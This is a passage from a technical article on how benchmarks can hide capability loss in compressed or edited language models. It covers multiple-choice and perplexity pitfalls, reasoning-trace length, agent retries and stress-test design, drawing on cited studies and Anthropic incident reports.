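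However, someone who already knew the answer had to pick it out of the ten. A user who doesn't know when the Azores were discovered can't do that, so they get the same wrong reply whether the right answer was demoted or erased. The difference matters mainly to the developer, who may be able to restore a demoted answer with little work.

In some languages the losses looked more permanent. Given ten attempts, the pruned model found the right answer to 59% of the Swahili questions that its top choice had gotten wrong, but only 12% of those in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had the highest share of answers that the model could pick but not produce, at 50%, so a model that can pick the right answer from scored options may still struggle to produce it.

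Smaller models in the Qwen3 family were another exception. Pruning damaged their scored-option results at least as much as their free answers, so multiple choice would have exposed the loss. Only the 8B and 14B models clearly showed the masking pattern. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store answers more redundantly, but they did not test this. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could pick but not produce 49.6% of the answers it had previously got right in both formats.

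### When the answer is longer than a few words

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the pruned model to repair it, using answers written by the original. The repaired model kept nearly 90% of the original's performance on tests with scored options, but only 63.4% on tests where it had to write solutions, code or summaries. The two groups used different tests, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. The 90% also includes credit for guessing.

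In a simpler experiment, the researchers gave three pruned models arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Pruning lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and repair training raised it to 51.1%. Trouble with writing long answers can't explain these first-token errors, and it can explain only part of what goes wrong in longer problems. In one longer problem, a pruned model set up the steps correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

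Relying on multiple choice can also lead a developer to choose the wrong compression method. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) compressed Qwen3-30B, which has 128 separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. They halved the number of experts, either by merging similar ones or by removing those that contributed least.

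| Version | Multiple choice | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.721 | 0.558 | 0.811 |
| Experts merged | 0.542 | 0.364 | 0.008 |
| Experts removed | 0.503 | 0.541 | 0.718 |

A developer who looked only at multiple choice would have preferred merging, which all but destroyed creative writing.

The last row also reverses the usual pattern, with coding almost intact and multiple choice down sharply. This is probably because the researchers used coding examples to decide which experts to remove. When they used general web text instead, coding performance collapsed. A free-answer test in one field can therefore miss damage that a broad multiple-choice test would catch, so an evaluator needs both.

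### Perplexity supplies the correct text at every step

Developers often check a compressed model by its perplexity, which requires no questions or answer key. The evaluator gives the model an existing text and records the probability p that it assigns to each actual next token:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Lower perplexity is better. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives every actual token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

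A perplexity test helps the model a lot by supplying the correct text before each prediction, whatever the model would have written, so one mistake can't lead to another. In ordinary use, the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

Small losses can therefore add up. Suppose a 200-token solution fails if any token is wrong. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time will complete 82% of its solutions, while one with 99.5% accuracy will complete only 37%. This example exaggerates the effect, because real models can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. Still, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in per-token accuracy would be easy to overlook in an average over a long text.

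Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Compressing LLMs* that perplexity can be misleading. When they pruned Vicuna, an early open chatbot, perplexity changed little until they had removed 45 to 60% of the weights. On factual questions without answer options, several pruning methods kept the model within 5% of its original performance when 20 to 25% of the weights were removed, but none did at 30 to 35%. Performance on MMLU declined more gently, which they attributed to the model choosing from the given answers instead of producing its own.

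They also supplied documents that contained the answer. With this help, the 7B model stayed within 5% of the original until they had removed about 40% of its weights, and the 13B model until about 50%. A supporting passage can hide a loss of stored facts, just as a list of options can. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model still holds a fact has to remove both. If users will always supply documents, a test with documents is closer to actual use.

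Later studies have found the same weakness in newer models. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks. Their ranking by perplexity matched their ranking by losses on classification, but not their ranking by losses on questions with numerical answers. Quantizing with GPTQ gave better perplexity than quantizing with AWQ, but worse results on the numerical questions.

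Perplexity can even improve while a capability declines. In *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents compressed open models, using perplexity as feedback. In one run, successive versions of a 27-billion-weight model improved in perplexity, coding and trivia, while their accuracy on school math problems fell from 88% to 72%. The math test had only 50 questions, so some of this eight-answer drop may be chance. In another run, three versions with perplexities between 3.252 and 3.258 answered 111, 104 and 115 of 150 questions correctly.

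*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of one way this can happen. It considers models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. It proves that if a model of a common type can copy some string with certainty, however long the string gets, then it must copy some other long strings wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity approaches zero, the value for perfect prediction. This happens because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If a model predicts 999 tokens with certainty but gives a probability of only 1% to the last one, which is the answer to the question, its perplexity is 1.005 even though it has failed.

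The proof shows that such failures must exist, but not how often users will meet them. Checking for a large rise in perplexity is still an easy way to reject a badly damaged model, although a good perplexity value is not enough to accept one. When Zhong and colleagues used a standard quantization method to compress the 27-billion-weight model to 8 gigabytes, perplexity rose from 3.2 to 7.5 and average accuracy fell from 74% to under 5%.

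### Edited models that received part of the answer

Researchers have also supplied the correct preceding words when testing edited models. Model editing changes a specific fact in a trained model without retraining it on a large dataset. For example, a researcher might edit a model to answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married.

In published tests, such edits succeed about 96% of the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to a set of questions. They then tested the edited models more realistically, letting them write their own answers and stop by themselves. The models answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly on average. The average across three models was 38.9%.

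The earlier tests used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of an answer after being given the correct words before it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator attaches the whole correct answer to the question and gets all the predictions in a single pass. The model sees "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it would have started with a different name. The earlier tests also gave partial credit for each matching token.

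Yang and colleagues measured the effect of teacher forcing separately, using Llama-3-8b and prompts with a task instruction. When the model had to continue from its own words, the score fell from 93% to 85% for one editing method, ROME, and from 84% to 59% for another, WISE.

Cutting answers short inflated the scores even more. The earlier tests had kept only as many tokens as the correct answer contained. When the models could finish their answers, accuracy fell from 78% to 56% for ROME and from 48% to 11% for WISE. Some edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it over and over, while others contradicted it. One correctly wrote "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

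An evaluator should therefore let both models write until they stop, up to a generous limit, and grade the whole answer. The reply about April 1st would still pass if the evaluator checked only whether the right words appear somewhere in the text, as Wen and colleagues did.

### When only the format has changed

Free-form answers can also make a loss look larger than it is, because a grader that matches exact words will count a change of phrasing or language as an error. Wen and colleagues may have counted some answers as lost when only the phrasing or language had changed.

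Better grading solves part of the problem. Chandak and colleagues recommend giving a second language model the question, the correct answer and the free answer, and asking it whether the two answers match. On math problems, they measured how well several graders agreed with a reliable rule-based check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even a grader with 1.7 billion weights reached 0.97 when it had the correct answer. A much larger model without the correct answer reached 0.72, and a multiple-choice version of the test reached only 0.26. The method works only if the question is specific enough to have one correct answer. The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether an answer such as "the 15th century" is precise enough for the Azores question, and apply the same rule to both models.

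A fair grader can't correct for a model misunderstanding what kind of answer the evaluator wants. To control for this, the evaluator can put one worked example in the prompt. For a question about a date, the example could be "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" followed by "1989", which shows that the answer should be only a year. The example should be in the language of the test, should not be one of the test items, and has to be the same for both models.

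Wen and colleagues tried this with one example per language. The gap between the original and pruned models shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian, and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. In Bengali it shrank only from 10.0 to 7.5, so confusion about the format probably explains little of the loss there.

An example explains the format, but it also makes answers of the right kind more likely, which may be enough to lift a demoted answer back to first place. We therefore can't conclude that the Arabic loss was almost entirely a matter of format. The evaluator should report the gap both with and without the example. The gap without it is closer to what users will experience if they just type a question. If the gap closes with the example, the developer may be able to fix the problem by adding an example to every prompt.

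Training is a stronger control than a single example. Shrestha and colleagues trained their pruned models on solutions that the original models had written for problems from the same collection as the math test. The pruned Llama model's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original's 79.3%. The pruned model had trained on so many answers of the expected kind that format is unlikely to explain the remaining 28-point gap.

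## Measuring what the right answers cost

A modified model can answer correctly without help from the test format and still have lost some capability, if it now needs more work to reach the same answer. DY, the patient who took 12 minutes over a face test, had a normal score but was abnormally slow. The third check looks for similar extra work in a model. The evaluator takes the items that the original and modified models both get right and compares how much text each model produced, how many attempts it needed and how much it wavered.

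The signs of compensation are indirect. A model that writes more before reaching the right answer may be compensating for damage, or the damage may have made it wordier.

### What to record, and on which items

Many current models write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards a final answer. The evaluator should run every item several times on both models, with the same settings and length limit, and keep the full traces.

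| Sign | What to record for each item |
|---|---|
| Longer traces | Tokens in the trace, counted separately from the final answer, and whether the trace hit the length limit |
| Hesitation | Words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" per 1,000 tokens |
| Self-corrections | How often the model replaces a result it has already stated, and whether that result was right |
| Tool calls and retries | Total calls, failed calls and repeats of a failed call |
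| Variation between runs | Share of runs that end in the right answer, and the spread in trace length |

The repeated runs matter because a single run can miss a drop in reliability. If the original model gets an item right ten times out of ten and the modified model seven times, one run of each will usually show both models answering correctly.

Comparing average trace length over the whole test is misleading because models write more when they answer incorrectly. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Wrong answers took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as right ones, whether or not the model was quantized. A model that makes more mistakes will therefore have a longer average trace even if its right answers use no more tokens than before.

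Difficulty is part of the reason. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) compared the shortest 30% of each model's answers with the longest 30%, for DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, and several smaller or compressed relatives. On a set of 30 competition math problems, the uncompressed R1 got 88.9% of its shortest answers right and 33.3% of its longest. A 70-billion-weight relative got 88.9% and 11.1%, both before and after pruning removed 30% of its weights. Each group contained only nine problems, but the pattern recurred on most of the other tests. Zhang and colleagues see it as a reason to make models less verbose. A simpler reading is that hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so these figures don't show whether the extra text did any harm.

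Both problems go away if the evaluator compares the models item by item, using only items that both get right in every run. For each item, the evaluator divides the modified model's average trace length by the original's, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios:

typical change in length = exp(average of ln(modified length / original length))

Comparing trace lengths on a log scale treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, and it limits the influence of a few runaway traces. Suppose the original model writes 1,000 tokens on each of 1,000 items, and the modified model does the same on 980 of them but loops until it reaches a 32,000-token limit on the other 20. Its average length rises by 62%, although its length is unchanged on 98% of the items. The evaluator should report the number of unfinished traces separately.

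Detecting a small change in reasoning length takes many test problems. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization*, the more heavily quantized versions of Qwen3-8B produced reasoning traces 2 to 3% longer than the original's, while the same model's traces varied in length by about 19% between runs. The difference was statistically significant over 1,319 paired problems but would have been undetectable over 50. It was also too small to matter to most users.

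The same precaution applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling software tools. *SteerDistill* (2026) reports the steps and tool calls of several quantized agents, averaged over the tasks each one completed, and notes that these averages cover different sets of tasks. An agent that completes only the easy tasks will look efficient on such a measure. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) uses a better design, comparing agents with and without shortened context on tasks they had solved in at least two of three attempts under both conditions. On one set of tasks, one way of shortening the context raised the number of model calls by about 180% for a Qwen model and 152% for Devstral. The study did not alter the models' weights, but its method would work just as well for a model whose weights had changed.

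Matching the items leaves out everything the modified model can no longer do. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit agents when a tool was temporarily unavailable. With one of the five prompts tested, the two recovered equally often on the nine tasks that both could complete when the tools worked. Over all tasks, the 8-bit agent succeeded 28.3 percentage points more often, mainly because it could complete many more of them when the tools worked. The evaluator needs the matched comparison to measure the resources used to get right answers, and the full item-by-item record to measure lost capability.

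### Longer traces on problems the model still solves

The clearest case of a model using more tokens while its score stays nearly the same comes from pruning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the weights in the main matrices of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to 85.7%, while its average reasoning trace more than doubled, from 386 tokens to 799. The average also rose from 380 to 751 among traces that finished, so traces that ran on without finishing don't explain the increase.

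The researchers split MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by how long the original model and slightly altered copies of it had needed to answer each one. The table shows how pruning affected each group.

| Problems | Typical change in trace length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter half | +19.8% | none |
| Next 30% | +13.4% | −3.2 |
| Longest 20% | +16.0% | −10.5 |

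An evaluator who tested only the shorter half of the problems would have found no loss of accuracy, but the traces were already a fifth longer. On the longest problems, the same model lost a tenth of its correct answers. Longer traces on easy problems are therefore a reason to test harder ones. However, this result comes from one model at one pruning level, and the size of the increase did not predict the size of the loss, since the group with the largest increase lost no accuracy.

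### Quantized models that talk themselves out of the answer

Researchers had already asked whether quantized models reason longer to make up for lost precision. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that traces stayed close to their original length under mild quantization and tended to grow under aggressive quantization, most of all in small models. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined what the extra text contained.

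The researchers tested five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on math, coding and science, using three quantization methods. At 8 bits, accuracy and the length of the reasoning traces stayed close to the original models'. The same was mostly true at 4 bits, though the smallest model was a partial exception. When it was quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, a common method, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 83.5%, while its traces grew 40%, from 2,664 tokens to 3,732. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen a drop of less than a point and missed the increase in length.

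At 3 bits, the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its traces grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With another method, GPTQ, accuracy at 3 bits dropped only to 71.6%, and traces grew by 32%.

Lotfi and colleagues sorted the small model's errors on MATH-500 into four kinds: overthinking, logic, arithmetic, and other errors, including formatting mistakes. In an overthinking error, the model reaches the right answer somewhere in its trace but fails to commit to it. The researchers used GPT-5 for most of the sorting, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched human judgments more than 95% of the time.

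Overthinking accounted for 19 of the original model's 72 errors and 139 of the 3-bit AWQ version's 265. In one example, the task was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The original model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The quantized model also worked out 255, but then it considered other meanings of "eight-digit", went on for nearly 5,500 tokens and never gave a final answer.

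Overthinking accounted for more than half of the damage from quantization, but a good deal of it had other causes. Lotfi and colleagues write that quantized reasoning models "do not fail because they cannot think", but in their own counts, errors other than overthinking rose from 53 to 126. Even if both models had kept every right answer they found, the quantized model would have scored about 75%, compared with 89% for the original.

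Trace length is also an unreliable way to compare damage across models. The next table gives averages over all five tests for 3-bit AWQ, including items the models got wrong.

| Model | Original accuracy | 3-bit accuracy | Change in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% | 29.0% | +149% |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5% | 57.3% | +23% |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7% | 66.7% | +14% |
| Llama 8B | 61.3% | 46.8% | +5% |
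| QwQ 32B | 79.0% | 72.9% | +6% |

Across all 28 combinations of model and quantization, larger accuracy losses tended to come with longer traces (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.73). But the Llama model lost 14.5 points of accuracy while its traces barely changed in length, so a model can be damaged even when its traces are a normal length.

### Comparing the models token by token

Lotfi and colleagues then asked where in a trace the two models differ. At each position, they gave both models the same problem and the same text so far, and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token. Comparing two finished traces wouldn't have shown this, because once the models have chosen different words, everything after that differs too.

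The measure they used is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q the quantized model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose that at one position the original gives "Therefore" 60% and "Wait" 40%, and the quantized model reverses them. The divergence is 0.081. If at another position the original gives a digit 99% and the quantized model 98%, with the rest going to one alternative, it is about 0.003.

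The researchers assigned the divergence at each position to the token the quantized model chose there, then averaged the divergence for each token that appeared at least 50 times. "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" were among the tokens with the highest averages, while mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest. The researchers also counted how often the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens appeared in the traces. The ratio of high-divergence to low-divergence tokens was 0.57 in the original model and 1.15 after quantization.

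As in the earlier account of why some answers flip, the proposed explanation is that a small disturbance matters most where the model was already unsure. The divergence at a position correlated at 0.92 with the original model's uncertainty there. Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions as at more certain ones. Quantization therefore shifts the model's predictions most where it might plausibly write "wait", and each "wait" can start a new line of reasoning.

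The low divergence on mathematical tokens is weaker evidence that the model's mathematics survived. Once a model has written "128 + 64 =", the next digits are nearly certain, so the two models have little room to differ. The model chooses which sum to do earlier, often in ordinary words. The test also supplies the text so far, as a perplexity test does, so the quantized model doesn't have to continue from its own mistakes.

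*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes that protection in pruned models. The researchers fed pruned models the original model's successful traces and measured how likely they were to stop where the original had stopped. On MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-weight model with 60% of its weights removed gave the stop token a probability of 0.92, but it often failed to stop when it generated its own traces. On problems that the original had solved, increasing pruning from 50% to 60% raised the share of traces that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

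About 40% of the unfinished traces contained the right answer, usually within the first 2,000 tokens or so, but the model kept generating until it reached the 16,384-token limit. As with the overthinking errors, the user gets no answer, however good the reasoning was.

### Whether the extra text does any work

A longer trace is a sign that something in the model has changed, but it is evidence of compensation only if the extra text is helping. Removing some of the text tests this. If the modified model relied on it, its accuracy should fall further than the original model's does under the same treatment. If accuracy holds or rises, the extra text was a symptom of the change and wasn't helping.

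Lotfi and colleagues removed it by making hesitation less likely. They listed 50 tokens, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "reconsider", and subtracted a fixed amount from each one's logit at every step. Subtracting 1 makes a token about 2.7 times less likely relative to tokens that aren't on the list. They tried eight amounts, from 0.5 to 4.

Averaged over six kinds of quantization and five tests, this shortened the 1.5-billion-weight model's traces by 12 to 23%, depending on the strength, while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. On MATH-500 with 3-bit AWQ, the best setting cut the average trace from 23,400 tokens to 12,900 and raised accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2%. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58.

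The controls make this more convincing. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalizing the 50 tokens on which the models agreed most, which were mainly mathematical, lengthened traces by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Making the hesitation words more likely lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. So the hesitation words influence both length and accuracy, and at least some of the extra hesitation was harmful.

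Across the five models, the penalty shortened traces by 4 to 28% at each setting's best strength, but some individual scores fell. The 3-bit AWQ version of the Llama model, for example, dropped from 80.4% to 77.6% on MATH-500. The researchers chose each best strength by its accuracy on the same tests, which overstates the gains for single settings, though not the 12 to 23% average. The penalty also shortened the original models' traces by 6 to 10%, usually with a small gain in accuracy, so the models were already overthinking before quantization made it worse.

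The penalty removed a symptom but left much of the loss in place. Even with the best penalty, the 3-bit model scored 24 points below the original on MATH-500.

Results for pruned models are similar. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that heavy pruning could make a model take longer to finish a test because it wrote so much more. Removing half the weights of one 7-billion-weight model in the standard way increased its time on MATH-500 from 23 minutes to 135 and lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 74.4%. When the model's own reasoning traces helped determine which weights to remove, the pruned model took 35 minutes and scored 90.0%.

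They also tried simply allowing less text. The table compares the original with a version pruned by 40% using the better method.

| Token limit | Original accuracy | Pruned accuracy | Original time (min) | Pruned time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 93.6% | 91.2% | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| 8,192 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 4,096 | 82.4% | 83.6% | 8.4 | 8.6 |

With the tightest limit, the original model lost 11.2 points and the pruned model lost 7.6. If the pruned model had been relying on its longer traces, it should have lost more than the original. The difference could easily be chance on 500 problems, but it doesn't support the idea of compensation. Token limits can also be chosen specifically to stress-test a model.

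Lucas and colleagues measured time in minutes, but an evaluator should count tokens instead. A model's running time depends on the hardware and on how the program batches requests, and a few endless traces can delay a whole batch.

How the evaluator shortens the traces affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues steered pruned models towards finishing by adding a fixed pattern to the running sum at one layer. They derived the pattern by comparing continuations that ended with ones that looped. Steering shortened the output by an average of 12% at 60% pruning, and it raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points in the six pruned versions that they report most fully. But when they cut one pruned model's reasoning off at a fixed point and made it answer, it was less accurate with 4,000 tokens than with 16,000. A hard cutoff removes useful steps along with the loops, so an evaluator who tried only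 the cutoff might conclude that the model needed all of its extra text.

A third way is to train the model to be brief, but the results are harder to interpret. Jing and colleagues trained both their pruned model and the original to prefer short solutions. On GSM8K, the pruned model's traces shrank from 799 tokens to 277 and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, while the original's traces shrank from 386 tokens to 141 and its accuracy fell by 3.0 points. The drops in accuracy were similar, so the pruned model probably didn't need most of its extra text. But it still wrote about twice as much as the original after the same training, and it may have needed some of that remaining extra text. The training could also have repaired some of the damage, since it included the original model's solutions to problems that the pruned model never solved.

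Other attempts to shorten traces have been less successful. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), which covers models of 4 to 30 billion weights, also found that quantized models repeated and rechecked earlier steps without getting more answers right. Trying to limit this through prompts and generation settings had inconsistent effects on accuracy. So although the extra text in these experiments was mostly useless, an evaluator can't assume the same is true for any given model.

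In the extreme case, scores are too low for anyone to suspect compensation. *STEPQuant* (2026) tested a Kimi model after crudely reducing the precision of its running memory of the text to 4 bits. On two sets of competition problems, the model wrote about 64,000 tokens per answer, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost nothing right.

### Agents that recover from their own errors

Retries can hide damage more effectively than long traces because the agent gets feedback from its environment. When an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software usually returns an error message, and the agent can try something else. If it eventually completes the task, the benchmark records a success.

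*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that a quantized agent's final task score was statistically equivalent to the original's, even though the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its list had nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. The paper attributes the steady score partly to the agent being able to correct such errors before the task ends, and partly to large differences in difficulty between tasks, which make small effects hard to detect.

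Quantization mostly amplified errors that the original agent already made, much as it did with overthinking. The quantized agent called each of the original's invented tools about 2.5 times as often as the original did, and only 0.18% of its calls to invented tools used a name that the original had never produced.

Unlike most of the extra hesitation in reasoning traces, a retry after an error message clearly helps the agent complete the task, which fails without the error message or the second attempt. Whether the benchmark masks a loss depends on where people will use the agent. If every bad call produces a clear error and costs a fraction of a cent, the agent still has the capability but costs more to run. If it works with tools that fail silently, or that send an email before anyone can stop them, the benchmark has hidden a loss that users will notice.

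### Two cases from Anthropic's deployed models

This kind of recovery has also contributed to a developer missing a problem in a product. Two incidents at Anthropic are instructive, though neither involved altered weights.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), and a later postmortem trace the complaints to three unrelated bugs in the systems that run the models. One misrouted requests, affecting 16% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output during generation. The third, a fault in a compiler (the software that translates programs into machine instructions), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes all three.

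Anthropic's evaluations had not caught the decline. The company said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining many of the conversations that went wrong.

This is a developer's own account of recovery hiding a real fault from its tests, but it doesn't show how much of the fault was hidden this way. Evaluations may also have missed the bugs because they were intermittent and most requests were unaffected. The model was intact and was correcting errors introduced by the software around it, so this is not an example of a damaged model working around its own damage. Counting self-corrections might have exposed the bugs sooner, but that is a guess.

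The second case began in March 2026, with complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, Anthropic traced them to three changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from it. Anthropic had also instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers within 100 words.

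Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction for several weeks without finding a decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

The first set of tests missed the 3% drop because none of them was sensitive to the change. The drop isn't evidence that the models had been compensating. But limiting these models' text made them worse at coding even though their weights were unchanged, so an evaluator who shortens a modified model's text has to do the same to the original.

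The deleted reasoning is more relevant to this check. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, which neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use had reproduced at the time. Users also reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic believes this was because the deletions stopped the system from reusing stored work, so the same conversation used more of a user's allowance. The increased usage did indicate a fault, but the fault was in the product's software. Before attributing such an increase to a modified model's weights, an evaluator should run the original model through the same software to see whether its usage rises too.

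## Stress tests that overload the substitute route

A modified model can match the original on ordinary items because its substitute route copes with ordinary items. The fourth check is a stress test, in which the evaluator gives both models a harder condition and sees which loses more. The measure is the modified model's drop minus the original's:

extra loss = (modified score without stress − modified score under stress) − (original score without stress − original score under stress)

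Suppose the original model's score falls from 92% to 84% under a stress, and the modified model's falls from 91% to 63%. The modified model has lost 28 points, 20 more than the original. Without the stress, the scores differed by only one point, a gap few evaluators would have investigated.

The measure combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. If both models answer 500 items in both conditions, the standard error of the measure in this example is about 3 points. With 100 items it is about 7 points, so the evaluator could easily miss an extra loss of 10 points. Using the same items throughout usually reduces the standard error.

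### Ceilings, floors and matched items

When two models score near 100%, a large difference between them changes the score very little. A model that scores 98.3% makes more than four times as many errors as one that scores 99.6%, but it is only 1.3 points behind. A harder condition can widen this gap, and the evaluator may then mistake an existing difference for a new one uncovered by the stress.

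One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. Log-odds spread out scores near 0 and 100%. The choice of scale matters for the results in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025), where five models had to find specific values hidden in long texts. The table converts the paper's fitted statistical results into percentages for a typical model and task. GPTQ and BNB-nf4 are two ways of quantizing weights to 4 bits.

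| Input length (tokens) | Original accuracy | GPTQ gap, points | GPTQ gap, log-odds | BNB-nf4 gap, points | BNB-nf4 gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99.6% | 1.3 | 1.51 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 64,000 | 77.9% | 6.4 | 0.34 | 14.3 | 0.70 |
| 128,000 | 60.2% | 14.2 | 0.58 | 27.8 | 1.15 |

Between the shortest and longest inputs, the GPTQ gap grows about tenfold in points but shrinks by more than half in log-odds. The original model almost never failed at 8,000 tokens, so the comparison there depends on a few errors. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where no score is near the maximum, both gaps grow on both scales. An evaluator should therefore start from an ordinary condition in which the original model gets perhaps 70 to 90% right. The invented example is a little above that range but still shows an extra loss of about 1.0 in log-odds. The result is safest when the modified model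 scores at least as well as the original in the ordinary condition and worse under stress, because changing the scale cannot reverse the order of two scores.

A test can hide capability loss when the undamaged model already scores near chance. Mekala and colleagues also used a test in which a model reads a novel and must correctly judge both a true and a false claim about it. Guessing scores 25%, and the original models scored only around 30%. Quantization lowered these scores less than it lowered retrieval scores, probably because they had so little room to fall.

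To match items for difficulty, the evaluator can run both models about ten times on each item without the stress. The evaluator then keeps the items on which the two models succeed about equally often, except those they always or never get right. Some items will pass this filter by luck, so the evaluator needs fresh runs to measure the unstressed scores.

To help interpret the result, evaluators can also test both models on unstressed items that are hard enough to bring the original down to its stressed score, 84% in the example. If the modified model scores 63% on these as well, it is worse at hard items in general, and the stress has not identified a particular route.

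### Choosing a stress by the route it blocks

Stress testing comes from the clinic, where a second task or a light dose of midazolam exposed deficits that ordinary tests had missed. But a language model does not tire, and it has no single supply of attention that a second task could use up. It passes every token through the same layers however many problems the prompt contains. An evaluator therefore can't assume that any extra load will reveal a hidden deficit, and has to specify which substitute route each stress is meant to block.

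Studies of compressed models support this caution, because harder tasks don't reliably show larger losses. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four Qwen models by various methods, gave them repair training, and tested them on more than 19,500 requests to control household devices, such as dimming a light. Requests for several actions or devices started from much lower accuracy than requests for one action, but each additional 10% of pruning lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 7.2 points against 7.7. For three of the five quantization methods in Mekala and colleagues' retrieval tests, the easiest task did not have the smallest loss.

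| Stress | Substitute route it should block | Support from modified models |
|---|---|---|
| Capped reasoning budget | Writing more to reach the same answer | Direct experiments, with results in both directions |
| No tools or documents | Looking up or calculating what the model can no longer supply | Direct for documents, plausible for tools |
| Several tasks in one prompt | Spending a long trace on one problem, or giving the same response to everything | Direct experiments |
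| Long or distracting input | Rough matching that works when little else competes | Clear extra losses, but an uncertain cause |
| Longer chains of steps | A method that is slightly unreliable at each step | Larger losses, mostly across different tests |
| Unfamiliar wording | Recognizing a familiar phrasing or format | Plausible, with indirect support |
| Random disturbance | Relying on thin margins or self-repair | Plausible, with indirect support |

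### Capping the reasoning budget

If a modified model keeps up its score by writing longer reasoning traces, limiting their length should lower its score more than the original model's. The software has to enforce the limit, because a model may exceed one given only in the prompt. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to 256 tokens, the model used 433 on average.

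The token limit also has to be low enough to block useful reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on two common math tests was essentially flat from 256 reasoning tokens upward, so a higher cap would not have blocked any reasoning the model needed. But a very low cap can make accuracy worse than it is without reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) allowed 256 tokens for reasoning and reserved another 256 for the answer, and accuracy was 56%, compared with 87% when the model answered directly. The evaluator should try several caps and include a run without reasoning.

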